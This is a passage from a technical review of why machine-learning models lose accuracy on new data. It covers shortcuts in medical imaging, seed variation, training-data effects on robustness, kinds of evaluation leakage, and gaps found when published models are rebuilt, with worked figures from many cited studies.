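The near-perfect scores disappear when both classes come from the same hospitals. In *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray* (2021), Castiglioni, Ippolito and colleagues trained networks on 250 patients with COVID-19 and 250 without it from two hospitals in Lombardy, Italy. The AUC was 0.89 in cross-validation and 0.81 on 110 patients who came to one of the hospitals the following week.

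Even these data contained a possible shortcut. At the second hospital, the negative X-rays came from the previous year, and staff had taken 99 of the 115 with the patient upright, but they had taken 87 of the 115 positive ones at the bedside. A program that called every bedside X-ray positive and the rest negative would have been right for 81% of that hospital's patients. The later test used only bedside X-rays from the first hospital, so this rule would have called them all positive. That may explain part of the fall to 0.81, and chance may explain some of it too, since the 95% interval for that figure runs from 0.73 to 0.87.

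In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) retrained ten published designs on 20,515 X-rays from 25 British hospitals. The best design had an AUC of 0.75 on an internal test, which used other X-rays from the same collection, and 0.78 on X-rays from hospitals in Leeds, which the researchers had kept out of the training data. Only one of the ten had a lower AUC in Leeds than on the internal test. With many hospitals supplying both classes, the internal scores were much lower than in the early papers but were a good guide to performance at another British hospital trust.

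Harkness and colleagues trained the best design on X-rays cropped to the area around the lungs, which removed markers near the edge of the image that a model could use as a shortcut. Its AUC in Leeds was 0.77, compared with 0.78 without cropping. The markers therefore contributed little to its score, although DeGrave and colleagues had found that such markers strongly affected a network trained on other data.

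Harkness and colleagues also changed which patients counted as negative. COVID-19 pneumonia looks much like other pneumonia on an X-ray, so in one version of the Leeds test they left out patients with other kinds. The AUC of the best design rose from 0.78 to 0.88. When they instead counted every kind of pneumonia as positive, the best design's AUC fell to 0.75, while three weaker designs did slightly better than on the original test. This suggests that those three had mostly learned to detect pneumonia in general.

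These comparisons are imperfect because the altered versions included only patients with a record of whether they had another pneumonia, and those patients may differ from the rest in other ways. Precision, the share of positive results that are correct, also rose from 34% to 98% when the other pneumonias were removed, but mostly because positive cases were more common. They made up 16% of the full Leeds set and, judging by the published scores, around 90% of the altered one. Still, the same weights gave AUCs from 0.75 to 0.88 on patients from one hospital trust. An external test that includes more patients with similar diseases can therefore produce a large drop in scores even if the model uses no shortcut.

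### Training the same network with different random seeds

Even when two teams use the same data and code, they may get models that behave differently at a new hospital. Many different sets of weights can fit the training data and do equally well on the internal test, and the random seed helps determine which of them training produces. If these models behave differently on other data, the training procedure is underspecified. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested for this as follows:

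1. Train the same network many times, changing only the random seed.
2. Check that all the resulting models have nearly the same internal score.
3. Test them on shifted data and measure how far their scores spread.

The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, each starting from the same weights, learned earlier from a far larger collection of images. For the shifted tests, they used altered ImageNet photographs and ObjectNet, which contains photographs of objects in varied positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy and the standard deviation across copies.

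| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

On pixelated images, the spread between copies of ResNet-50 was more than 20 times as large as on the original images. If the scores follow a normal distribution, two random copies would differ by at least 3.4 points about a third of the time. The internal score correlated only weakly with accuracy on the altered images, so it was little help in choosing a better copy. BiT was much more accurate on all the shifted tests, but its copies varied more than those of ResNet-50 on images with altered contrast.

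D'Amour and colleagues found similar effects in medical models. They trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting weights in the last stage of training. Their AUCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera that was missing from the training data than on the standard test. The new camera's test set was much smaller (287 images compared with 3,712), but a statistical test indicated that this was unlikely to explain the extra variation (p = 0.007). The evidence was weaker for a network that classifies skin conditions. Accuracy varied more than expected by chance for one skin type (p = 0.03), but the researchers examined several types and call the result exploratory.

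A paper that reports one trained model therefore gives the external accuracy of one copy out of many. The usual confidence interval doesn't include the variation between copies. A team that retrains the network with the original code might match the internal accuracy to within a tenth of a point and still get an external accuracy several points higher or lower. If one method beats another by two points on shifted data and each was trained only once, the difference may be due to the random seeds. Training several copies and reporting the range of their external scores would show the size of this variation.

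But differences between seeds explain little of the average drop in these experiments. Accuracy was 56 points lower on pixelated images than on the originals, while the standard deviation between seeds was only 2.4 points. If every copy loses about the same amount of accuracy, the seed is not the main cause. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures that the training data make almost unavoidable. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, and a model has to use the ink to get the best possible internal score on such images, whatever its seed.

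### Why CLIP lost less accuracy on new photographs

Changing the training images can affect the average drop much more. In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, an image model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, but CLIP models lose about 6. CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, so it was unclear which differences made the drop smaller.

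In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested the possible causes separately. They measured effective robustness, which is how much more accurate a model is on new data than an ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy would be. This makes the comparison fair to weaker models, since accuracy on new photographs usually rises with accuracy on the old ones.

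Earlier work had ruled out two of the possible causes. Training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, so the number of images was not the cause. CLIP's developers had also found that the network's architecture and size made no difference.

To test whether captions make a network more robust, Fang and colleagues found the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of the ImageNet training photographs. They trained one network to match these photographs with their text, as CLIP does, and another to predict the usual class labels. The network trained on text was no more robust than the one trained on labels. The researchers also took about 15 million captioned photographs and turned the captions into class labels by searching them for the names of ImageNet classes. A network trained on these labels, without any language model, did about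 as well as one trained in CLIP's way. Only changing the training images made the networks much more robust. Captions helped indirectly, by making it possible to train on more varied images without labelling each one by hand.

The networks trained on ImageNet captions were much weaker than CLIP, reaching at most 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, so the same result might not hold for stronger models. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

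More recent experiments show that the composition of the training data can also make a model less robust. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied traces that people cannot normally see, such as those left by a camera or JPEG compression. These traces can be linked to the subject of a photograph. In a large collection of internet images, for instance, photographs of football tended to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

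In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned one of 22 compression settings to each ImageNet class. They compressed some of the training images with the setting for their class and the rest with random settings. As the share compressed with the class setting rose, a ResNet-50 became more accurate on test images with the same link between class and compression, but less accurate on the original test images once the link was strong. An internal test with the same link would therefore have shown an improvement while accuracy on ordinary photographs was falling. Training on images with random blurring, colour changes and conversion to grey made networks less sensitive to traces such as those left by compression.

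### Shortcuts in larger pretrained models

A larger and more varied collection of images might weaken any single shortcut. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, examined 194 models that, like CLIP, learn from images and text. They used two tests with known shortcuts. In CelebA, the model must recognise blonde hair but may rely on the person's gender. In UrbanCars, it must tell city cars from country cars, and both the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can mislead it. For both tests, they report accuracy on the group where each model did worst, such as country cars shown in a city.

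The table gives the rank correlation of each score with the size of the model and the size of its training set.

| | ImageNet accuracy | Worst group in CelebA | Worst group in UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training images | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models did better on ImageNet but not on UrbanCars. Larger models often have more training data as well, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared pairs of models that differed only in size. The larger model in each pair was on average 2.6 points more accurate on ImageNet and 4.2 points less accurate on the worst group in UrbanCars. However, on UrbanCars 12 comparisons favoured the larger model and 13 the smaller one, so size made no reliable difference there.

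ImageNet accuracy was also a poor predictor of worst-group accuracy in UrbanCars. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% scored 31%, 74% and 86% on the worst group. Guessing would give 50%, so the model that scored 31% was probably relying on the background or the nearby object.

The choice of training images had a larger effect. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7% on the worst group, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered collection of similar size. The two collections were used to train different kinds of model, so Sarridis and colleagues go too far in attributing this gap to filtering alone. But among models of the same kind, larger and better filtered collections also tended to give better results.

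Large models that answer questions about images make similar mistakes. For example, a model may say that it is raining because someone in a sunny picture is holding an umbrella. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 questions that can lead to such mistakes and tested 15 models on them, including OpenAI's o3. The models answered 15% to 38% of these questions correctly, while guessing would have given 41%. On ordinary questions from the same benchmarks, they answered 64% to 85% correctly.

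This gap looks larger than it would in normal use because of how the researchers selected the questions. They started with 11,225 questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had got wrong and kept only those where GPT-4o and human reviewers agreed that a misleading cue was to blame. They then generated images with and without the cue, and kept a question only if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. The 124 remaining questions are about 1% of the original mistakes. Because the selection was strict, this is a minimum for the share of GPT-4o's mistakes caused by shortcuts, but the experiment confirmed only that small share.

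Yang and colleagues also found that training can reduce the problem. After extra training on images with misleading cues, one model's accuracy on questions with unfamiliar cues rose from 35% to 78%. But its performance on ordinary questions fell by 14%, so some of the cues it had learned to ignore were probably useful.

In medicine, researchers have looked for shortcuts in large models that learn from microscope slides of tissue. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten of them. The hospital a slide came from was easier to predict than the type of cancer it showed, and classification errors tended to involve other slides from the same hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a later analysis by Kömen and colleagues, in which none of 20 models was fully robust to differences between hospitals. Models with more training data tended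 to be more robust (correlation of 0.69).

A model that contains information about the hospital doesn't necessarily fail at a new one. Li proves this for a simple case in which the core feature always predicts the label correctly and the shortcut usually does so in training. Regularised logistic regression gives the shortcut some weight, but never enough to outweigh the core feature, so the model makes no mistakes even where the shortcut is misleading. Some evidence from real slides is also more encouraging. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft tissue tumours, deliberately varied the stain and the scanner and found that several large models still performed well, particularly after training that included a few slides with different staining.

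### Drops that do not need a shortcut

Researchers usually run these experiments on datasets where they already suspect a shortcut, so the results show that shortcuts can cause large drops in accuracy, but not how often they do so in published work. How often also depends on how strong the shortcuts are in ordinary data. In the compression experiment by Stojnić and colleagues, weak links between class and compression caused no noticeable loss of accuracy. On the scale they used, the natural link in ImageNet was 0.047, about half as strong as the weak link they created by compressing a tenth of the images according to class. Compression is therefore unlikely to explain much of the 12-point drop on ImageNet-V2.

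Comparing images with and without a shortcut can also exaggerate its effect. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites a network for detecting collapsed lungs. Its AUC was 0.94 on X-rays with a chest drain and 0.77 on those without one. The network may well have used the drain as a clue, but patients without a drain may also have smaller collapses that are harder to see, in which case even a network that had never learned about drains would do worse on them. Testing the network on the same images with the drain digitally removed would be better.

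A model can lose all its accuracy on new data even when the source of the training images is unrelated to their labels. In *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 300 chest X-rays, half showing COVID-19 and half normal. All came from one Spanish hospital and the same model of Fujifilm machine, so the network could not use either to predict the label. The researchers then tested it on X-rays from a second hospital.

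| Machine at the second hospital | What differed from the training data | Loss of AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm, same model | Hospital | 0.098 |
| Carestream | Hospital and image processing | 0.189 |
| General Electric | Hospital, image processing and detector response | 0.335 |

The network did no better than guessing on the General Electric images. That machine's detector responds linearly to radiation, while the other two respond logarithmically, so the same lungs produce different pixel values. The researchers consider this the main obstacle, though the General Electric machine also processed its images differently, and each test set had only 94 X-rays of different patients. A network trained on 300 images from one type of machine is also unusually likely to fail on another. Still, the experiment shows that an unfamiliar scanner can be enough to cause a large drop in accuracy.

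New cases may also be harder. All ten designs that Harkness and colleagues tested had lower AUCs on X-rays from Granada, Spain, than on those from Leeds, by 0.02 to 0.10. Of the 426 positive X-rays from Granada, 76 showed no visible sign of COVID-19, and no network can detect a disease that left no trace in the image, whatever features it learned in training. Another 100 showed only mild signs, and the models routinely failed on mild cases.

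The labels also followed different rules. A Spanish X-ray counted as positive if the patient had a positive laboratory test within 24 hours of it. For a British X-ray, the test could be up to 14 days before or 28 days after. The British labels also relied on laboratory tests alone, so those data probably include patients with no visible signs too. The study does not report how many, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from harder cases, different labels or shortcuts. Radiologists could help separate these causes by grading the X-rays from both countries on one scale and comparing cases of equal severity, much as Engstrom and colleagues compared photographs of equal clarity.

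## Audits that find leakage in the original evaluation

A score can also fall at a new hospital because the original score was too high. Researchers audit for this by keeping the original dataset, correcting how the first team split or cleaned it, and usually retraining the model. If the score drops, the errors they corrected could explain a similar drop elsewhere without any distribution shift.

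The most common fault these audits find is leakage, where a model is trained on information it would not have in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered reviews from 17 fields and counted 294 affected papers. Their online list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields at its last update, in May 2024.

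The true number of affected papers is probably higher, because most reviewers read the papers but not the code. But the count is a poor measure of how common leakage is, because the share of papers with problems ranges from 18 of 122 in one review of brain imaging to 17 of 17 in a review of satellite imaging, and many of the reviews list only the faulty papers.

### Five forms of leakage

The simplest form of leakage is an example that appears in both the training and test sets. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, audited the public brain scans that most papers on tumour classification use. In the most popular collection, 28.8% of the test images had a near-copy in the training set. That collection also contains 82.9% of the images in another collection, SARTAJ. A team that trains on the first collection and reports SARTAJ as an external test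 is therefore mostly testing its model on images from the collection it trained on.

**The same person or recording** can appear on both sides even when no two files match. Suppose a dataset has $k$ images of each patient, and each image goes into the test set with probability $q$. Ghosh, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *When Cell Crops Share a Parent*, point out that a test image then has a relative in the training set with probability

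$$1 - q^{\,k-1}.$$

When a random fifth of the images go into the test set, the chance that a test image has another image of the same patient in the training set is 80% with two images per patient and practically 100% with 13. One source of the brain scans has 3,064 images from 233 patients, about 13 each. Vangala and colleagues could trace 201 test images to a patient, and 95.5% of those images had another image of the same patient in the training set.

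A third form of leakage is **preprocessing all the data** before splitting it into training and test sets. When one class is rare, researchers often create artificial examples of it by blending real ones with their nearest neighbours. If they do this before the split, some training examples are partly made from test examples. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) cites work by Vandewiele and colleagues showing that this inflated test accuracy on data about pregnancy and birth.

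Other kinds of preprocessing usually matter much less. Roth (2026) compared leaky and clean procedures on 2,047 tabular datasets in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*. Steps such as rescaling the features using all the data raised the AUC by less than 0.005 on average. Reporting the best of ten random seeds raised it by 0.045. Roth did not test images or text, so these effect sizes may not carry over to most neural models.

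Some datasets include **a feature that stands in for the label**. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found an extreme case in a popular collection of real and fake news articles. The real and fake articles have no topic labels in common, so a program using only the topic label classifies every article correctly.

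The last form of leakage is using **future data to predict the past**. Many datasets of computer code mix old and new programs at random. A model that looks for security flaws can then train on the repaired version of a function and be tested on the older, flawed version. On 14 of Roth's datasets with genuine dates, ignoring the dates raised the AUC by 0.023 on average.

### Civil-war forecasts

Kapoor and Narayanan also re-analysed research on civil war prediction themselves. Several political scientists had reported that newer methods, such as random forests, predict civil wars far better than logistic regression. From 124 papers, Kapoor and Narayanan selected every one that predicted civil war, used separate training and test sets, and shared all its code and data, which left 12. None of the re-analysed methods was a deep neural network.

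Four of the 12 papers had leakage, and they were the only four that claimed the newer methods performed better. One team had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Two had wrongly reused a dataset whose missing values had already been filled in, and one had used proxies for the outcome as predictors. After correction, the newer methods did no better than logistic regression in three papers, and in the fourth their lead in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. Roth found preprocessing leaks almost harmless on average, but here they were enough to overturn published conclusions.

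Kapoor and Narayanan also found that nine of the 12 papers gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared methods. One paper reported an AUC of 0.85 from a test set with only 11 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for that AUC.

### Splitting by person instead of by recording

In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a model that detects depression from speech is tested on the same people it was trained on. They used interviews with 189 people, 56 of them depressed, and cut each person's speech into segments.

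1. They set aside 38 people and put half of their segments, 714 in all, into the test set.
2. They trained one model on 5,117 segments from the other 151 people.
3. They trained a second model on 4,403 of those segments plus the remaining 714 from the 38 test speakers.

A speech network called Wav2Vec 2.0 scored 97.65% when its training data included the test speakers and 58.74% when it did not, with the same amount of training data and the same test in both cases. Another network in the study scored 54.76%, and its other results are consistent with giving the same answer for every segment, so 58.74% is only four points better than a constant answer. The sample of 38 people is small, but chance could not plausibly produce the 39-point gap between the two Wav2Vec 2.0 results.

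Each person gave one interview and has one label, so a model that recognises the voice can determine the label from the speaker's identity alone. The second model could identify the speaker 91% of the time, compared with 2.6% by guessing.

Kapoor and Narayanan do not count such overlap as leakage if the claim is only about people the model already has data on, such as patients a clinic follows over time. But these data cannot support that claim well either, because they include only one interview per person and so can't show whether a model would detect that a patient had recovered.

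Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025), in *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, trained more than 100,000 models on recordings of the brain's electrical activity and found the same problem. When they shuffled four-second pieces of the recordings between training and test data, three of four networks detected Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease with almost 100% balanced accuracy. When they kept all of each person's pieces in either the training or the test data, the median balanced accuracy for Parkinson's ranged from 85.4% for the smallest network to 53.3% for a deeper one.

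Accuracy dropped much less when the task was to tell which fist a person was moving or imagining moving. Everyone in that dataset did the task with each fist, so recognising the person does not reveal which fist it was. Del Pup and colleagues cite a review of 63 studies in which only 27% had clearly avoided putting data from the same person in both the training and test sets.

Even a split by person can leak if researchers use the test people to decide when to stop training. When Del Pup and colleagues did this while leaving out one person at a time, the deeper network appeared best at detecting Parkinson's, with a median of 100%. The smallest network performed best once they used separate people for stopping and testing.

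### Finding security flaws in code

Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, audited datasets for training models to find security flaws. Exact copies of functions in the training set made up 12.7% of the flawed functions in the test set of one dataset, BigVul, and 18.9% in another. They built a new dataset, PrimeVul, by merging four older ones, removing copies and relabelling the functions. They used the oldest 80% for training and the newest 10% for testing, and kept functions from the same repair in the same set.

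The table shows results for StarCoder2, a 7-billion-weight language model for code. F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and $R$ is sensitivity (the share of flaws found).

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 96.2% | 68.3% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 97.1% | 3.1% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 97.0% | 18.1% |

StarCoder2's accuracy rose slightly while its F1 fell sharply, so a paper that reported only accuracy would not have shown the drop. Only 2.7% of the functions in PrimeVul's test set are flawed, so a program that called every function safe would be 97.3% accurate, which is better than StarCoder2.

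Leakage explains only part of the fall in F1. By a rough calculation, removing the exact copies from BigVul's test set would lower F1 by about six points at most, even if the model had found every copied flaw. Near-copies and functions from the same repair may account for more of the fall. But PrimeVul also has a smaller share of flawed functions, which by itself lowers F1, and its labels are much more accurate. When experts checked samples, only 25% of the functions that BigVul marks as flawed were actually flawed, compared with 86% to 92% for PrimeVul's two labelling methods.

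Testing on pairs, each with a flawed function and its repaired version, removes the difference in class ratio from the test data. StarCoder2 classified both functions correctly in 35.2% of BigVul's pairs. After retraining, it did so in only 2.3% of PrimeVul's pairs and classified both functions as safe in 88.3%. The class ratio in the test data therefore doesn't fully explain the lower accuracy on PrimeVul, although a model trained on very few flaws also learns to flag fewer functions. These models date from 2024, but *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) still uses PrimeVul as the common benchmark for comparing newer detectors.

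### Leaving out difficult cases

Researchers can also raise a score by choosing which classes or examples to include. Kapoor and Narayanan count this as leakage when a study's claim covers the cases left out. Their example is a study on diagnosing autism that excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest.

In *Designing and Evaluating Speech Emotion Recognition Systems*, Antoniou, Katsamanis and colleagues (2023) re-ran published models on IEMOCAP, a set of recordings of ten speakers. Most researchers use four classes: neutral, sad, angry, and a combined "happy" and "excited" class. The developers of a network called GLAM dropped the happy recordings, kept the excited ones, and reported an accuracy of 73.7%. Antoniou and colleagues got nearly the same accuracy when they also dropped the happy recordings, but a much lower one when they included them.

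GLAM's accuracy was 63.8% under the recommended protocol. This protocol also keeps the test speakers out of the training data, so the ten-point fall reflects both the missing recordings and the loss of shared speakers. For four other models, published scores with and without shared speakers differ by 6.5 to 6.9 points. If GLAM gained about as much from shared speakers, the missing recordings account for roughly three points of its fall.

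The choice of recordings matters within the remaining classes too. GLAM's developers reported 81.2% on improvised conversations alone and 71.4% on scripted ones.

### Telling leakage from a harder test

Correcting a split to remove leakage can also make the task harder. Ghosh and colleagues worked with images of single cells cropped from microscope photographs of cervical smears. Cells from one photograph share its stain, lighting and focus. Keeping all the cells from a photograph on the same side of the split lowered accuracy from 97.1% to 96.2% on the SIPaKMeD dataset and from 90.5% to 78.4% on CRIC. But the training cells then came from fewer photographs, and this reduced variety could lower accuracy even without leakage.

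To separate the effect of leakage from that of more varied training data, they made four kinds of training set from SIPaKMeD, each with 1,100 cells, and used the same test cells for all of them. The training cells came from either 504 or 720 photographs, and each set either included or excluded other cells from the test photographs. Including those cells raised accuracy by 1.73 points, while using more photographs made no difference, so the higher score on SIPaKMeD came from leakage. They did not repeat the experiment on CRIC, where the gap is twelve times as large.

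Examining a model's features or saliency maps is a poor substitute for such an experiment. When Ghosh and colleagues erased most of the information that a simple classifier could use to identify the photograph from a network's features, the network's advantage from leakage stayed the same. Saliency maps did not distinguish leaky models from clean ones either. In the depression study, the evidence that the model relied on voices is therefore the fall in accuracy when only the overlap changed. The 91% speaker identification doesn't prove that the model used voices to make its predictions.

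Removing duplicates from the test set without retraining can also miss leakage. Vangala and colleagues removed the 460 near-copies from the brain-scan test, and the average balanced accuracy of nine networks changed by less than one percentage point. The training data still contained other images of the same patients and a difference between sources. A program that read only file properties, such as size and compression settings, separated scans with and without tumours with 95.9% balanced accuracy, compared with 98.9% for the best network.

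The near-copies may also have been easier or harder than the other images to begin with. Vangala and colleagues tested this with two models that had not been trained on these collections. One did better on the near-copies and the other did worse.

Verma's audit of the news articles shows how to measure several causes in turn. For a simple word-counting model that never saw the topic label, removing duplicates and the name of the news agency that supplied the real articles lowered F1 only from 99.4% to 98.1%. Verma then tested the best of several such models on topics missing from its training data, and its F1 fell from 99.1% on the cleaned data to 80.7%. But the share of fake articles had also fallen, from 46% to 12%. With the original ratio restored, F1 was 94.3%, so the change in ratio accounts for about 13.6 points of the 18.4-point drop, and the new topics and sources for about 4.8.

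DistilBERT, a neural model, had a higher F1 on the random split (99.9%) but only 68.9% on the new topics at the original ratio. The kinds of leakage Verma removed cannot explain that fall. The likelier cause is a shortcut, because all the real articles came from one news agency and the model could learn to recognize its house style.

A split by date raises the same difficulty. It stops a model from training on data newer than its test set, but new code may also differ from old code, so part of PrimeVul's drop could come from distribution shift rather than leakage. An auditor could check by training two models on equal numbers of functions, one on old code only and the other on a mix of old code and recent code from unrelated projects, then testing both on the same new functions. If the second model did much better, the age of the code would matter even without leakage. In Verma's articles,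 which cover only a few years, splitting by date made almost no difference.

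## Attempts to rebuild published models, and the details papers leave out

Accuracy can also fall because the re-tested model differs from the published one. To test a published model on their own data, teams often have to rebuild it from the paper, and papers leave out details. Researchers measure the effect of this by testing the rebuilt model on the original test set. Any difference from the published score is the implementation gap defined in the first section.

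### One network rebuilt in steps

Mirakyan, Hambardzumyan and Khachatrian (2018), in *Natural Language Inference over Interaction Space*, described in unusual detail how they rebuilt DIIN, a network that reads two sentences and decides whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. They did not know at first that the code was public, so they worked from the paper. They then corrected their version using the original authors' answers and, later, the code.

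| Version of DIIN | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Published | 88.0% |
| Rebuilt, with guesses for the missing layer sizes | 84.5% |
| With the layer sizes the original authors supplied | 82.2% |
| After correcting the learning rate, a penalty on large weights and a borrowed component | 86.4% |
| With two further layers found in the code | 86.3% |
| With a different sequence of optimizers | 87.3% |

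The paper did not give the sizes of the layers that process the letters of each word, so the team tried several combinations and kept the best. When they switched to the true sizes, accuracy fell by 2.3 points. By mistake, they were still using a learning rate of 0.1 instead of 0.5 and a penalty on large weights that was ten times too small. The guessed sizes had probably offset some of the effect of these mistakes. The effect of one missing detail on accuracy depends on what else is wrong, so nobody can give a general figure for it.

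The biggest improvement, 4.2 points, came when the team fixed those two mistakes together with their version of DenseNet, an image network that DIIN uses in modified form. The team had used someone else's public version, which applied its operations in a different order and left out some weights. They had also misread a sentence in the paper and built two of one kind of block instead of three. They noticed because their network had a different number of weights from the original. They suggest that every paper report this number, since it takes only a few words and lets anyone rebuilding the model catch such errors.

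The released code also differed from the paper's description. According to the paper, training switches to a second optimizer (the rule that turns errors into changes of the weights) once progress stalls, but the released code had that step disabled. The code also checked accuracy on the validation set every 1,000 steps, and more often as accuracy rose, but the paper did not mention how often to check. The rebuilders checked only every 7,849 steps, so they had fewer chances to save the network when its accuracy was high.

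The final version came closest to the published score, but it used three optimizers in a sequence the team devised itself. A similar score is therefore weak evidence that a copy is faithful. The team also ran the original code, which reached 88.3% on the validation set, very close to the reported figure. They could not run that model on the test set because the program had not saved it, but their own models' scores on the two sets never differed by more than about half a point. The published accuracy was therefore probably sound, and most of the shortfall came from the rebuild.

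### Settings the authors did not know they had chosen

The DIIN paper does not include how the network's starting weights were set, because this was left to the software's default. Such defaults differ between software packages and can change from one version to the next. Someone who rebuilds the model in another package may get a different network even if they follow every setting in the paper.

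Released code helps, but it may not match the paper. In *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) to compare 36 papers from ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, with their released code. The agents recorded 238 places where the code did not do what the paper stated.

| What the paper and code disagree about | Disagreements | Papers affected |
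|---|---|---|
| Training settings such as the learning rate | 41 | 26 |
| The quantity that training minimises | 41 | 22 |
| Data | 40 | 20 |
| Network design | 33 | 18 |
| Evaluation procedure | 30 | 20 |
| Training procedure | 22 | 16 |
| Definition of the reported measure | 21 | 13 |
| Other | 10 | — |

No person checked these findings, so the counts are rough. They also don't measure how much each disagreement changes the results. One paper gives a learning rate of 0.0001, but its training scripts and 171 saved configurations use 0.001. Nobody has tested which rate works better.

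For a few cases, Wang and colleagues report results before and after a correction. An agent rebuilding the HELIX model restored the network design described in the paper but kept the training settings that came with the code, including a batch size (the number of examples per training step) of 32. The average error was 0.153. Another version of the code had a matching design, a batch size of 8 and a slightly lower learning rate. With those settings, the error fell to 0.130, which agreed with the published result.

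A fault in preparing the data can do more damage than a wrong training setting. One program took the label of each image from the name of its folder. All 10,000 validation images were in a single folder, so the program gave them all the same label, without producing an error message. The loss, a measure of error that training is meant to reduce, was 8.90. Sorting the images into the right folders brought it down to 2.29, close to the 2.30 in the paper.

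Sometimes a rebuilt model is right but the final calculation is wrong. One paper measures how far four formulas found by a model are from the correct ones, but doesn't say how to combine the four distances. An agent rebuilding the model added them up and reported 60, whereas the average was 15.

### An onset detector that stayed below its published score

Even with the original data, a team may not find the detail that a paper left out. Gong and Serra (2018), in *Towards an Efficient Deep Learning Model for Musical Onset Detection*, rebuilt a network that detects when notes begin in a recording. They used the original recordings and the same split into training and test sets. The published F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 90.3%, but the rebuilt network reached 86.7%.

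Gong and Serra knew of two differences between their network and the original. The original received three versions of each sound, analysed with windows of different lengths, while theirs received one. Using all three raised the score to 87.2%. The original also used a different learning-rate schedule and a fixed 300 epochs (passes through the training data), but adopting these brought no improvement. About three points remained unexplained. An unlucky random seed probably isn't the cause, since the score comes from eight separately trained networks.

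The paper's reviewers disagreed with Gong about who should explain the gap. One reviewer wrote that the low score cast doubt on all the experiments. Gong replied that the original author should have released the training code. Trained models were public, but they did not contain the information needed to train another one.

The gap between the rebuilt and published scores also limited what the study could conclude. Gong and Serra found that a network with 28% as many weights did as well as their rebuilt one, scoring 86.5%. That is almost four points below the published score, and a reviewer asked whether the smaller design could reach it. If the missing detail helps large networks more than small ones, the larger design would score higher once that detail was included.

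### How much training settings are worth

ResNet-50's design has barely changed since 2015, but researchers have greatly improved its training. With close to the original training settings, it classifies about 76% of ImageNet's test images correctly. In 2021 Ross Wightman, Hugo Touvron and Hervé Jégou reached 80.4% with the same design and the same training photographs. They altered the photographs more heavily during training (augmentation), changed the optimizer and the loss, and trained for 600 epochs instead of the usual 90 or so.

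By comparison, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points across the 50 copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour and colleagues trained with different seeds. The gain is also larger than the gain from using a much larger network. ResNet-152, which has three times as many layers, scored 78.3% in tests by Recht and colleagues. If a paper says only "we trained a ResNet-50", the model's accuracy could therefore fall anywhere in a range of at least four points.

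Differences in tuning have misled researchers about which designs are better. In 2017 Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom used the same extensive automatic search to tune several kinds of language model. The LSTM, a design from the 1990s, did better than more recent designs. In 2019 Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues examined 18 neural methods for recommending products or films. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and much simpler methods often beat six of the seven.

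The problem also affects recent papers. Apicella, Xompero and Cavallaro (2025), in *Visual Affordances*, reviewed models that predict what a robot can do with an object it sees, and found that inconsistent training setups made comparisons between the models unfair.

The measure used to choose the final model is another setting that papers treat as a minor detail. Dening, Kavak and colleagues (2026), in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*, tested its effect on ten methods that predict how long it will be until an event such as a death. On each of 49 datasets, they chose training settings in three ways:

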